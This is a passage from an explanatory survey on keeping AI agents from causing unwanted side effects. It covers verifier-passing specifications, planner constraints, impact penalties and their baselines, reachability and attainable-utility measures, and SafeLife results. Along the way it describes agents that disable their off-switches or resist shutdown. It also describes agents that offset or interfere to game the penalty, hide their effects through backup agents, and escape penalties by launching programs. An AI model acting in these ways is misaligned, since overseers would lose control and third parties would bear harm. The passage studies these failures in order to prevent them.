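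A specification can pass a verifier and still constrain the program very little. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed a verifier, nearly all written by six language models and the rest by two older tools. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases, the "specification" was just the original method with nothing added, which a verifier accepts trivially.

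To test the others, they took known inputs and correct outputs for each method and used the verifier to check whether the specification allowed them. They then changed the outputs, for example by adding 1 to a number, and checked whether the specification ruled them out. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications allowed at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and ruled out at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Houdini, an older tool, had the highest pass rate with the verifier, but largely because its preconditions were contradictory. In 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so there was nothing left to prove.

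Several of the models were old by 2026, but newer ones also failed often. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, met the same standard on 60% of the tasks in one benchmark and 25% in another. When it was given its test scores while working, its success rates on tests it had not seen rose to 75% and 41%.

Misu and colleagues didn't test frame conditions, but a similar test seems possible. One could keep the correct final volume of 100 litres, change the neighbours' number from 500 to 400, and use the verifier to check whether the specification rules this out. The specification at the start of this section would fail this test.

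### Telling a planner what to leave alone

A planner can apply such restrictions while choosing its actions. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose two kinds of instruction, each about some condition C.

The instruction *dont-disturb*(C) applies at every step. If $W_0$ is the starting state and $W_j$ the state after step j, a plan of n steps must satisfy

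$$\text{if } C \text{ is true in } W_0, \text{ then } C \text{ is true in } W_j \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from 1 to } n$$

The instruction *restore*(C) applies only at the end:

$$\text{if } C \text{ is true in } W_0, \text{ then } C \text{ is true in } W_n \text{ or the goal contradicts } C$$

Neither instruction requires the agent to repair what was already broken when it received its orders. They differ in priority as well as timing. The agent must refuse an order if carrying it out would require violating a *dont-disturb* instruction, but an order takes priority over tidying up.

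For the disk, the protected condition might be that every file is on backup tape or still exists. When the planner considers deleting `paper.tex`, which is not on tape, it finds a violation and has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow* the effect, if it was already true at the start. This doesn't apply, because the file exists.
2. *Confront* it, if the effect happens only under some condition that the planner can prevent. Deletion is unconditional, so this doesn't apply either.
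3. *Evade* it by making the protected condition true in another way, which here means copying the file to tape first.
4. *Refuse* the action and look for another plan.

If the controller had the instruction *dont-disturb*(the neighbours have water), it could not use Plan B, even for the extra 0.0099, because the instruction limits which plans are allowed and isn't weighed against the score. A *restore* instruction would be much weaker. The controller could cut off the neighbours at eleven and reconnect them at noon, provided they had water at the end. The instruction would still give it a reason to reconnect them, which the tank criterion alone does not.

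The method for tidying up can also miss a clean plan. It first finds a plan for the goal, ignoring mess, then adds cleanup steps. If the first stage picks an action whose mess can't be removed, the planner skips that part of the cleanup, even if another action would have made no mess. Weld and Etzioni didn't encounter this problem in the cases they studied, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

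Their guarantees hold only if the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, every action is deterministic, and nothing except the agent changes the world. The description of each action must also list every change it causes, including indirect ones, so whoever writes it has to solve the ramification problem by hand.

A strict *dont-disturb* instruction also rules out filling the tank if doing so has even a one-in-a-million chance of bursting the neighbours' pipe. A looser version requires somebody to choose a maximum acceptable probability.

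Later planners have kept the idea of a hard limit. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), the person who defines the planning task still has to write a formula that must stay false throughout the plan, and the planner learns to recognize states from which a violation is inevitable.

### When nobody has listed what to protect

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), reduce the author's work by giving the planner a general rule. Their simplest rule is to reach the goal while changing as few other fluents as possible. After reaching the goal, the planner must check off every fluent outside it. Each changed fluent adds a penalty of 1 and unchanged fluents add nothing, so the plan with the lowest penalty makes the fewest unrequested changes.

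Not every change matters equally, so they also propose counting what other agents can no longer do. If the neighbours could run a bath before the controller acted but can't afterwards, that counts as a side effect on one of their goals. The planner finds such effects by saving a copy of the final state and simulating each agent's attempt to reach each of its goals from there. A third rule counts the plans that stop working, even if the agent could still reach its goal another way.

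In one of their test problems, a robot truck must reach a factory but leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily squares, and the truck can clean up at most three of them. The table compares this problem with one problem each from *storage* and *floortile*, two standard planning domains.

| | Wildlife | Storage-c | Floortile-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested changes, ordinary plan | 17 | 14 | 6 |
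| Unrequested changes, fewest-changes plan | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Goals blocked, ordinary plan | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Goals blocked, fewest-changes plan | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Goals blocked, plan that protects goals | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Making fewer changes helped other agents in *storage*, made no difference to the animals, and blocked a goal in *floortile* that the ordinary plan had left open. These examples are small, but they show that the number of changed fluents is an unreliable guide to harm. Protecting goals takes more computation, and in the wildlife problem planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds.

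Like Weld and Etzioni's rules, these need a full model of the actions. Klassen and colleagues add that the model's fluents must be detailed enough to show, for example, whether a vase is broken. Protecting goals also requires a list of what other people may want and a model of what they can do. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot protecting the listed goals might make other goals harder to achieve. The planner considers only what people can do after it has finished, so it ignores a neighbour who needs water while the tank is filling.

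The goal also takes priority over these general rules. If every plan that fills the tank cuts off the neighbours, the planner will choose the least disruptive one, whereas an agent with the right *dont-disturb* instruction would refuse. An author who can name something that must never happen is therefore better off forbidding it and using the general rules for everything else.

Some side effects change what people know or believe without damaging any object. If a robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards, for example, the owner no longer knows where the cups are. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend an existing method to avoid some of these effects, but consider the general problem open. A planner can account for these effects only if its model includes people's beliefs. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian,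 Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) regard incomplete models as inevitable for systems that work outside controlled settings.

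## Penalizing outside change: choosing what to compare with

A *dont-disturb* instruction protects only what somebody thought to name. An *impact penalty* needs no such list. It subtracts points for changing the world at all, in the hope that the changes it discourages include the harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues write most proposals of this kind in one form:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

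Here $s_t$ is the state at time t and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified. The *baseline* $b_t$ is the state that the penalty compares with $s_t$. The *deviation measure* d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the *penalty weight* λ sets the penalty for each unit of deviation.

The examples below measure change as 1 if some stated fact, such as whether a vase is broken, differs from the baseline, and 0 if it doesn't. Even with a measure this simple, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the baseline. Researchers have mostly tried three baselines: the world as it was at the start, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step.

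### The world as it was at the start

The starting state is the easiest baseline to use, because the agent can record it and doesn't have to predict what would have happened otherwise. It works well if only the agent changes the world.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested what happens when the world also changes without the agent's involvement. In a small grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can do so equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. But once the customer has eaten, the agent is penalized because the world no longer matches its starting state. With two of the three deviation measures tested, the agent took the dish off the belt.

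They call this *interference*. A workshop controller with the same baseline would have a reason to stop the neighbours from running a bath, because the bath would use water that was in their boiler when the controller started.

Taking a fresh snapshot before every action creates a different problem. A reader suggested this under Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published as Vika, 2020), and another replied that the agent would then resist being switched off. The snapshot shows an agent that is running and able to keep running, so letting somebody stop it would count as a large change.

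### The world if the agent had never acted

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make this a definite event, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent compares what it expects if the signal got through with what it expects if the gas blocked it. The blocked case isn't quite a world without the agent, since its designers would probably try again. Later researchers mostly use a simpler comparison, in which the agent is on but does nothing at every step.

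With this baseline, the customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to intervene. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this into a general test of whether the agent would still do anything if the task reward were removed. If it would, the penalty is giving it a reason to interfere. In a world without chance, an agent with the never-acted baseline passes, because doing nothing matches the baseline exactly.

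Chance makes this harder. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose the agent compares the real room with a separate random simulation of what might have happened. If the agent does nothing, the vase's state differs between the two 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). If it guards the vase, the state differs only 10% of the time, so the agent has a reason to get in the person's way. The fix is to use the same random outcomes in both worlds. A programmer can do that in a simulation by reusing the random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else.

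The never-acted baseline has a worse problem, called *offsetting*, in which the agent cancels the consequences of its own earlier actions so that the world looks less changed. For example, if the conveyor belt carries a vase instead of the sushi, the vase will fall off the end and break at step 4 unless the agent takes it off. As in Krakovna and colleagues' test, the agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. In this example, the agent takes the vase off at step 2 and is penalized λ for every step at which the vase's condition differs from the baseline, where it is in pieces from step 4 onwards.

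- If the agent leaves the vase somewhere safe, the two worlds differ at 17 steps, and it scores 50 − 17λ.
- If it puts the vase back at step 3, the vase breaks at step 5. The worlds differ only at step 4, and the agent scores 50 − λ.

If the extra move loses no points, putting the vase back raises the agent's score for any λ above zero. At λ = 1, the agent gets 49 points if it puts the vase back to be destroyed and 33 if it keeps the vase. If the move loses c points, putting the vase back raises the score whenever 16λ is more than c. A small enough λ would therefore save the vase but do little to discourage other damage. In the tests, five of the eight penalties with this baseline led to offsetting. Two others did not penalize reversible changes, so the rescue added no penalty for the agent to cancel.

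Offsetting can do more harm the longer an agent has been operating. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that people may have made decisions that rely on an old change. For example, an agent that built a bridge would have a reason to pull it down even after a village had grown up on the far side.

Sometimes, though, we want the agent to undo what it did. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. The vase would be intact if the agent had never acted, so the never-acted baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door. The penalty does not distinguish an effect like the open door, which was only a way of getting out, from one like the unbroken vase in the conveyor belt example, which was the point of the rescue.

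### The world if it had done nothing at this step

The *stepwise baseline*, from work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The calculation needs only the previous state, which suits standard learning methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it avoids penalizing one action several times or penalizing inaction.

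In its simplest form, a stepwise penalty misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing more. The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*. The agent predicts how the world would continue if it did nothing further, both from the state after its action and from the state after doing nothing, then compares the predictions. This requires a good model of the world and a long enough forecast. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) describes a model that learns a related comparison directly. For a single action, it represents which future events become more or less likely relative to a reference, leaving out what would happen anyway. The model predicts effects rather than penalizing them, but a stepwise penalty needs similar predictions.

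Rollouts still don't lead the agent to close the door. When the agent opens it, the forecast includes a broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty of λ. The broken vase then becomes the default, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but that outcome differs from the new default, so with a yes-or-no measure the agent is penalized by λ again.

The table shows the total penalty in all three cases. With the starting-state and never-acted baselines, the agent receives a single penalty at the end. With the stepwise baseline, it receives a penalty after each action, calculated using rollouts. The last column shows a hybrid that Krakovna proposed.

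| | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the customer eat (wanted) | λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the sushi away | 0 | λ | λ | λ |
| Keep the rescued vase safe (wanted) | 0 | λ | λ | λ |
| Put it back on the belt | λ | 0 | 2λ | 2λ |
| Close the door (wanted) | 0 | 0 | 2λ | 0 |
| Leave it open | λ | λ | λ | λ |

The starting-state baseline fails in the sushi example, the never-acted baseline fails in the rescued vase example, and the stepwise baseline fails in the door example. Vika gives a more serious version of the door problem, in which a car accelerates towards a red light with a pedestrian in the road. Once the car is moving, running the light is the default, so the stepwise baseline gives the car no reason to brake.

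### Repairs for offsetting

The hybrid starts as the never-acted baseline, but restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives its task reward. The rescued vase therefore becomes the default as soon as the agent is rewarded for rescuing it, but the open door doesn't, because the reward comes only at the shop. At each restart, the agent is also penalized for the delayed effects it has already set in motion.

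This handles all three cases, but it assumes that rewards are rare and mark real completion. If a designer also gives points for progress, such as getting through the front door, the open door becomes the default too early. A courier rewarded for each parcel would reset the baseline all day, making it close to the stepwise baseline. Any cleanup also has to happen before the reward, because a controller that cuts off the neighbours and collects its point at noon would have no reason to reconnect them afterwards. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this kind of reset "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer to what the right baseline is.

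Her other suggestion is to keep the baseline and fix the reward. The conveyor belt reward was badly designed because it rewarded removing the vase, not the vase being whole. In the first version of that test, the agent repeatedly put the vase back and took it off again to collect more points. If the agent instead earns 1 point for every step the vase is off the belt, and λ = 1, keeping the vase safe scores 19 − 17 = 2, while putting it back scores 1 − 1 = 0.

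Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no distinct finished state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. This last drawback is especially awkward for a bounded goal, because rewarding the controller for every minute that the tank stays full gives it an incentive to influence what happens after noon, which the deadline was supposed to remove.

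Naiff and Goel consider a limited time window as a compromise. The agent chooses a whole policy for the window and compares it with doing nothing during that time. With a window of an hour, the agent would close the door but leave the old bridge standing. It could still undo what a task was meant to achieve within the hour, and it would not count any harm that came later.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

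Both do-nothing baselines work best when inaction is harmless, which it isn't in a moving car. On a winding road, the car would crash if the agent stopped acting at any point, so the stepwise baseline always includes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. With a yes-or-no measure, it would even receive a penalty of λ for steering safely round the bend. The never-acted baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a fast-moving car from a human driver.

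It may not even be clear what doing nothing means. A toy environment has a do-nothing action, but a controller holding a valve half open could "do nothing" by keeping it there, letting it spring shut or losing power.

An obvious fix is to compare with a sensible default, such as following the road. Experts can sometimes write such a policy, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always possible. A commenter under Vika's post suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent normal behaviour. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, choose a baseline action for each state, which can be the action with the least known harm, the one overseers disagree about least, or doing nothing. Their method limits how often bad outcomes occur by making the agent fall back on this action when necessary, so it depends on the fallback being safe.

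Whatever the default is, the agent gets no penalty for harm that the default would also have done. If the "dumber" driver speeds through villages, the agent isn't penalized for doing the same.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses do-nothing baselines alongside a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, whose baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. Kosoy uses this baseline to judge performance, but a penalty on side effects could use the same idea. A person asked to rescue the vase would leave it whole, so the baseline would be a whole vase and the agent would have nothing to offset. This approach requires predicting what the person would do, and it is of little use for tasks that no person can manage.

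### Reasons to do nothing, or to hold the world still

If the comparison covers enough of the world in enough detail, every action changes something, so a yes-or-no measure gives every action the same penalty, λ. The workshop controller scores 0.99 − λ for Plan A, which fills the tank normally, and 0.9999 − λ for Plan B, which also seizes the neighbours' supply. Doing nothing scores 0. The controller never picks Plan A, whatever the value of λ, because it picks Plan B if λ is below 0.9999 and does nothing if λ is higher.

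Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma for both do-nothing baselines in environments that react strongly to small disturbances, such as the weather. The dilemma gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting what its actions will change. It matters less if the environment is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, because the agent can avoid those and still do its job. A graded deviation measure can help by penalizing Plan B more than Plan A.

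A penalty on outside change also makes the goal less bounded. The tank criterion alone depends on one volume at noon, but once an impact penalty is subtracted, the score depends on everything the comparison includes, possibly the whole world. With the never-acted baseline, the agent gains by keeping everything in the comparison on the course it would have taken without the agent. Suppose the pump wakes a neighbour, who catches an earlier tram than usual. The controller could reduce the deviation by holding up the tram. In extreme versions of this *stasis incentive*, the agent alters its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or spreads through the galaxy to keep everything else on its expected path.

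This is a serious objection to using such a penalty on a strong optimizer, which could delay trams, whereas a weak controller couldn't. The stepwise baseline removes much of the incentive to do this, because the neighbour's early start is part of the default by the next step. But the optimizer could probably still get around the penalty by starting a program, since that is a single action. A program that fills the tank and also removes every trace would cause less deviation than one that only fills the tank.

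### Consequences that people want

Some outside changes are the purpose of the task. If an agent cures a disease, people notice that they are well, hospitals lose income and the population grows. None of this would have happened without the agent, so the never-acted baseline counts all of it as deviation. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that the agent might therefore hide the cure from the patients, or kill as many people as it saved to keep the death rate on its expected course.

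Leaving the region out of the comparison helps only a little. The patients' health would no longer count as a deviation, but the hospitals' income still would.

Exempting every consequence of completing the task from the penalty would exempt too much. Suppose the task is to paint all cars pink, and the agent uses paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves. Drivers noticing the new colour and the paint spreading over everything else are both consequences of the finished job. We accept the first but not the second because of what we value, and the penalty was supposed to work without our having to specify our values.

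Another idea is to exempt from the penalty any effect that most ways of doing the job would cause. If the job is to paint something pink, the agent would not be penalized for the paint being visible, but it would be penalized for using paint that multiplies, which very little pink paint does. But this would also exempt the radioactivity typically released when a nuclear power plant is shut down, and an agent doing that job should release less than that if it can.

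Armstrong and Levinstein change the comparison instead. They pick an announcement A that people would make after a success, and compare only worlds that contain it:

$$P(\text{world} \mid \text{AI on}, A) \quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{world} \mid \text{AI off}, A)$$

In one example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one. A is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance without the AI. The AI's world then has to resemble one in which people got the same result by luck. The AI isn't penalized for making people rich, because they get rich in both worlds, but it is still penalized for taking over the stock exchange.

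In the disease example, the method would compare the outcome with a world where someone found a cure without the AI. People recover and hospitals lose income in that world too, so the agent has no reason to hide those effects. But the method works only if success without the AI is reasonably likely. If a cure is nearly impossible without the AI, the few worlds that contain one may be very strange, and resembling them wouldn't ensure safety.

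Their simpler option is to exempt the AI's output, such as a message, from the penalty. The penalty still discourages other routes of influence but does nothing to make the message safe.

They also describe a way to get a large effect from two agents that each have a small one. An asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. Alice supplies one and Bob the other, and each agent's goal covers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate changes very little and incurs almost no penalty. The laser hits because both agents are in fact on. The arrangement fails if the agents can move around and detect each other, because neither has a sensible way to act on what it observes.

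### The backup agent

Armstrong also noticed that two agents can hide each other's effects when nobody wants them to. Suppose the workshop has two controllers with the same task, and either takes over if the other stops. Together they carry out Plan B and cut off the neighbours' water. The first controller works out what would have happened if it had done nothing, and finds that the second would have cut off the water anyway, so its deviation is 0. The second controller's deviation is 0 for the same reason. A single controller would have received a penalty of λ, but these two receive none.

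An agent could create this situation for itself by building a backup during one task and benefiting from it in the next. If the baseline restarts with each task, the backup becomes part of the new baseline. If the baseline carries over, the agent has a reason to influence which tasks it gets, for example by steering its programmers towards ones that change less.

Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a related risk, that the small effects of many agents could add up to a large one. Their remedy is to make each agent indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. In the backup case, each controller would compare the actual world with one in which neither controller runs. The neighbours have water in that world, so each controller incurs the penalty λ for cutting it off. Armstrong and Levinstein describe their remedy as a patch for one particular issue, with no proof that others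 don't remain. Somebody also has to specify which systems count as other agents. A contractor whom the controller has paid to finish the job if it stops could serve as a backup just as well, and might not be on the list.

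## Penalizing outside change: choosing the measure and the weight

A useful penalty has to grow with the size of the change, so an author needs a graded deviation measure d and a weight λ. With a yes-or-no measure, a controller loses the same λ for waking a neighbour as for draining the whole street. Naiff and Goel describe a formal definition of low impact as elusive. Some candidate definitions compare descriptions of the world, and others compare what an agent could still do in it.

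### Comparing coarse descriptions

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world with a very long list of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds belong to the same *cell* if every variable on the list has the same value in both, with continuous values sorted into ranges. Let X mean that the AI is on, and let $V_w$ be the list of values in world w. The measure is

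$$R = \max_w \big|\, P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \,\big|$$

The deviation is the largest amount by which switching on the AI changes the probability that the world ends up in any one cell.

Suppose the measure for the workshop tank uses only one variable, whether the water pressure in the street is normal at noon. Suppose also that the chance of normal pressure is 98% if the controller is off, 97% if it fills the tank in the ordinary way (Plan A), and 48% if it also seizes the neighbours' supply (Plan B). Compared with leaving the controller off, Plan A deviates by 0.01 and Plan B by 0.5.

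Armstrong and Levinstein want the measure to include millions or billions of variables, so that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The variables can be roughly defined, because they only have to distinguish between worlds. For example, "the closing numbers of the stock exchange" might mean the signal on a certain wire. But whoever defines the measure has to leave out variables tied directly to the AI being on, such as its own electricity use. The measure also has to stop the AI before it controls the world, since after that it could set every variable to its expected value.

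Taking the maximum over single cells can miss a large change that is spread across many cells. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to land in any of a million cells, and that with the AI it is equally likely to land in any of a million others. Every possible outcome has changed, but each cell's probability has changed by only one in a million, so R is 0.000001. Adding up the changes would detect this. The maximum works better against an AI that steers the world into one particular cell. Armstrong and Levinstein mention "softer" versions of the maximum without settling on one.

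They also suggest measuring impact by how much randomly sampled data from, say, 50 years later an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on. The less data the reasoner needs, the larger the impact. They also propose measuring how much the AI's being on changes the expected value of any utility function in a large set. Later researchers developed a similar idea into measures they could test.

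### Comparing what remains possible

An agent can tidy up a moved chair but not a smashed vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore looked at *reachability*. If the best policy for getting from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\big[\gamma^{N}\big]$$

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, this is simply the highest probability of ever getting there.

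The obvious measure is *unreachability*, one minus the reachability of the baseline state. Its trouble is that any irreversible act makes the baseline unreachable, so breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both give the maximum of 1. *Relative reachability* instead averages over all states s how much harder each has become to reach from the actual state $s_t$ than from the baseline $b_t$:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(b_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

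*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. If $V_r(s)$ is the most reward of kind r that the agent could collect starting from s, the measure is

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|} \sum_{r} \big|V_r(b_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

The difference shows up in a row of four squares, with a robot on square 1 and a crate on square 2. The robot can push the crate to the right but can't pull it or get past it. The robot and crate can be in six arrangements: one with the crate on square 2, two with it on square 3 and three with it on square 4. The baseline is the starting arrangement, since nothing moves unless the robot does.

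After one push, the robot can no longer return to the starting position but can reach the other five, so relative reachability with γ = 1 is 1/6. After two pushes, the crate is stuck at the end of the row. The robot can no longer reach three of the six positions, and the measure is 3/6.

For attainable utility, suppose the three auxiliary goals are to have the crate on square 2, on square 3 and on square 4. Each is worth $0.9^n$ if the robot needs $n$ steps to achieve it, and 0 if it can't.

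| | Crate on 2 | Crate on 3 | Crate on 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | – |
| After one push | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | (1 + 0.1 + 0.09)/3 ≈ 0.40 |
| After two pushes | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1 + 0.9 + 0.19)/3 ≈ 0.70 |

Unreachability would be 1 in both cases, so it gives the robot no reason to stop after one push.

Part of each average comes from goals that became *easier*, because attainable utility counts gains in ability as well as losses. In Plan B, the neighbours' water and power would make the controller better at many things, which a measure that counts only losses would ignore. But penalizing gains can also obstruct changes that people would like, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

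In a later paper, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for staying able to do *future tasks*. The agent imagines that some unknown task i will follow the present one in the same surroundings, and it earns a bonus according to how quickly it could finish. In a world without chance, the bonus is

$$r_{aux} = \beta\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n_i')}$$

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, $n_i$ is the number of steps the agent would need from its actual state, and $n_i'$ is the number it would need from the baseline. β sets the importance of future tasks, and D is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ before that.

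The maximum is there to prevent interference. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, $n_i'$ is infinite for any task that needs the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by snatching the dish. The bonus also turns out to give the same incentives as relative reachability in worlds without chance, because

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \gamma^{n'} - \max\big(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0\big)$$

and the agent can't affect $\gamma^{n'}$.

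Thinking about later tasks can help a robot even if nobody cares about side effects. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a short-sighted planner clears a block out of the way by putting it in a region that the next task needs, then has to move it again. A planner that counts the expected effort of later tasks puts the block somewhere better the first time, with slightly more initial effort. But this protects only what the robot itself will need, so it wouldn't protect the neighbours' bath.

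### The first tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested their measures in a grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it aside, where it can still be moved. Both routes make the starting state unreachable, so the agent with the unreachability penalty took the shortest one whichever baseline it used. The agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties took the longer route.

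In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five small grids. At each step, AUP subtracts from the task reward the change in attainable utility caused by the agent's action, compared with doing nothing. The agent earned 1 point for its task, and the researchers secretly deducted 2 if it caused the side effect they were looking for. The 30 auxiliary reward functions used to measure attainable utility assigned random numbers to states, so they contained no information about crates or people.

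| | Crate in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling off-switch | Undoing a rescue | Stopping a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP with forecasts | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP without forecasts | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

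The table mostly compares design choices. Relative reachability counted only losses and used a baseline in which the agent never acted. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their design choices instead.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because of the off-switch. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch *increases* its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this.

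It also explains why the forecasts matter. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 point for every step that the agent stays on, with a discount of 0.996. Disabling the off-switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing the two actions one step ahead therefore gives a difference of only 1. If the forecast instead assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing, it ends in shutdown, and the difference is nearly 250.

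Forecasts of this kind can also overstate the agent's effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may need a series of actions, such as jumping and then landing, and that the forecast leaves out every action after the first. If the workshop controller opens the inlet and then does nothing, the tank overflows, so a penalty based on the forecast would include a flood that the controller was going to prevent by shutting the inlet. They suggest forecasting with the policy the agent will actually follow.

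Random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate grid. Turner and colleagues attribute this to correlation between goals. A crate wedged in a corner gets in the way of many unrelated goals, so even a small random sample is likely to include some of them.

The future-task agent also did well in the small grids. When Krakovna and colleagues calculated the bonus exactly, the agent left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the vase grid, the box grid or a puzzle with two boxes. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, so they used a neural network to estimate the bonus there. The agent then averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus.

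### SafeLife

These grids have few states and usually one thing to break. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns earn nothing, but they are fragile, and disturbing one cell can cause changes far away.

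To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the game run on after the agent finishes and average 1,000 successive states. They do the same for a run without the agent. The score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two averages, which is roughly the least work needed to turn one pattern into the other by moving cells. Moving a pattern slightly therefore adds little to the score, and two patches of random growth with similar density count as nearly the same. The agents they trained on points alone did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

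In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Their single auxiliary reward came from a network trained to compress each view of the game into one number. They compared AUP both with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty and with a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Penalty on every changed cell |
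|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build near random growth | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% | about the same | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |

The simple penalty limited side effects well in the three tasks where little changed on its own, because the agent had caused almost every change. It failed when cells also appeared at random. AUP was more robust, but it still left between a quarter and three-quarters of the damage. The results with four and eight auxiliary rewards surprised Turner and colleagues, because extra rewards had reduced side effects in the small grids.

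These results are encouraging for agents of 2020, which learned by trial and error and had no model of the penalty. They are weak evidence about an optimizer that can study the measure and look for plans that escape the penalty.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) later used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that was meant to carry over to new tasks. Other researchers asked why preserving random abilities should help at all.

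### A theorem about waiting for the real goal

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an agent that doesn't yet know its true reward function. It has only a probability distribution over candidates. At each step there is a probability p that the designer reveals the true one, and from then on the agent pursues it perfectly. They prove that, until then, the agent does best by maximizing

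$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,E[R(s)] + p\,E[V^*_R(s)]$$

with a discount of (1 − p)γ. The first term is the reward that the agent expects now. The second is how well it could do, averaged over the candidates, if it learned the truth now.

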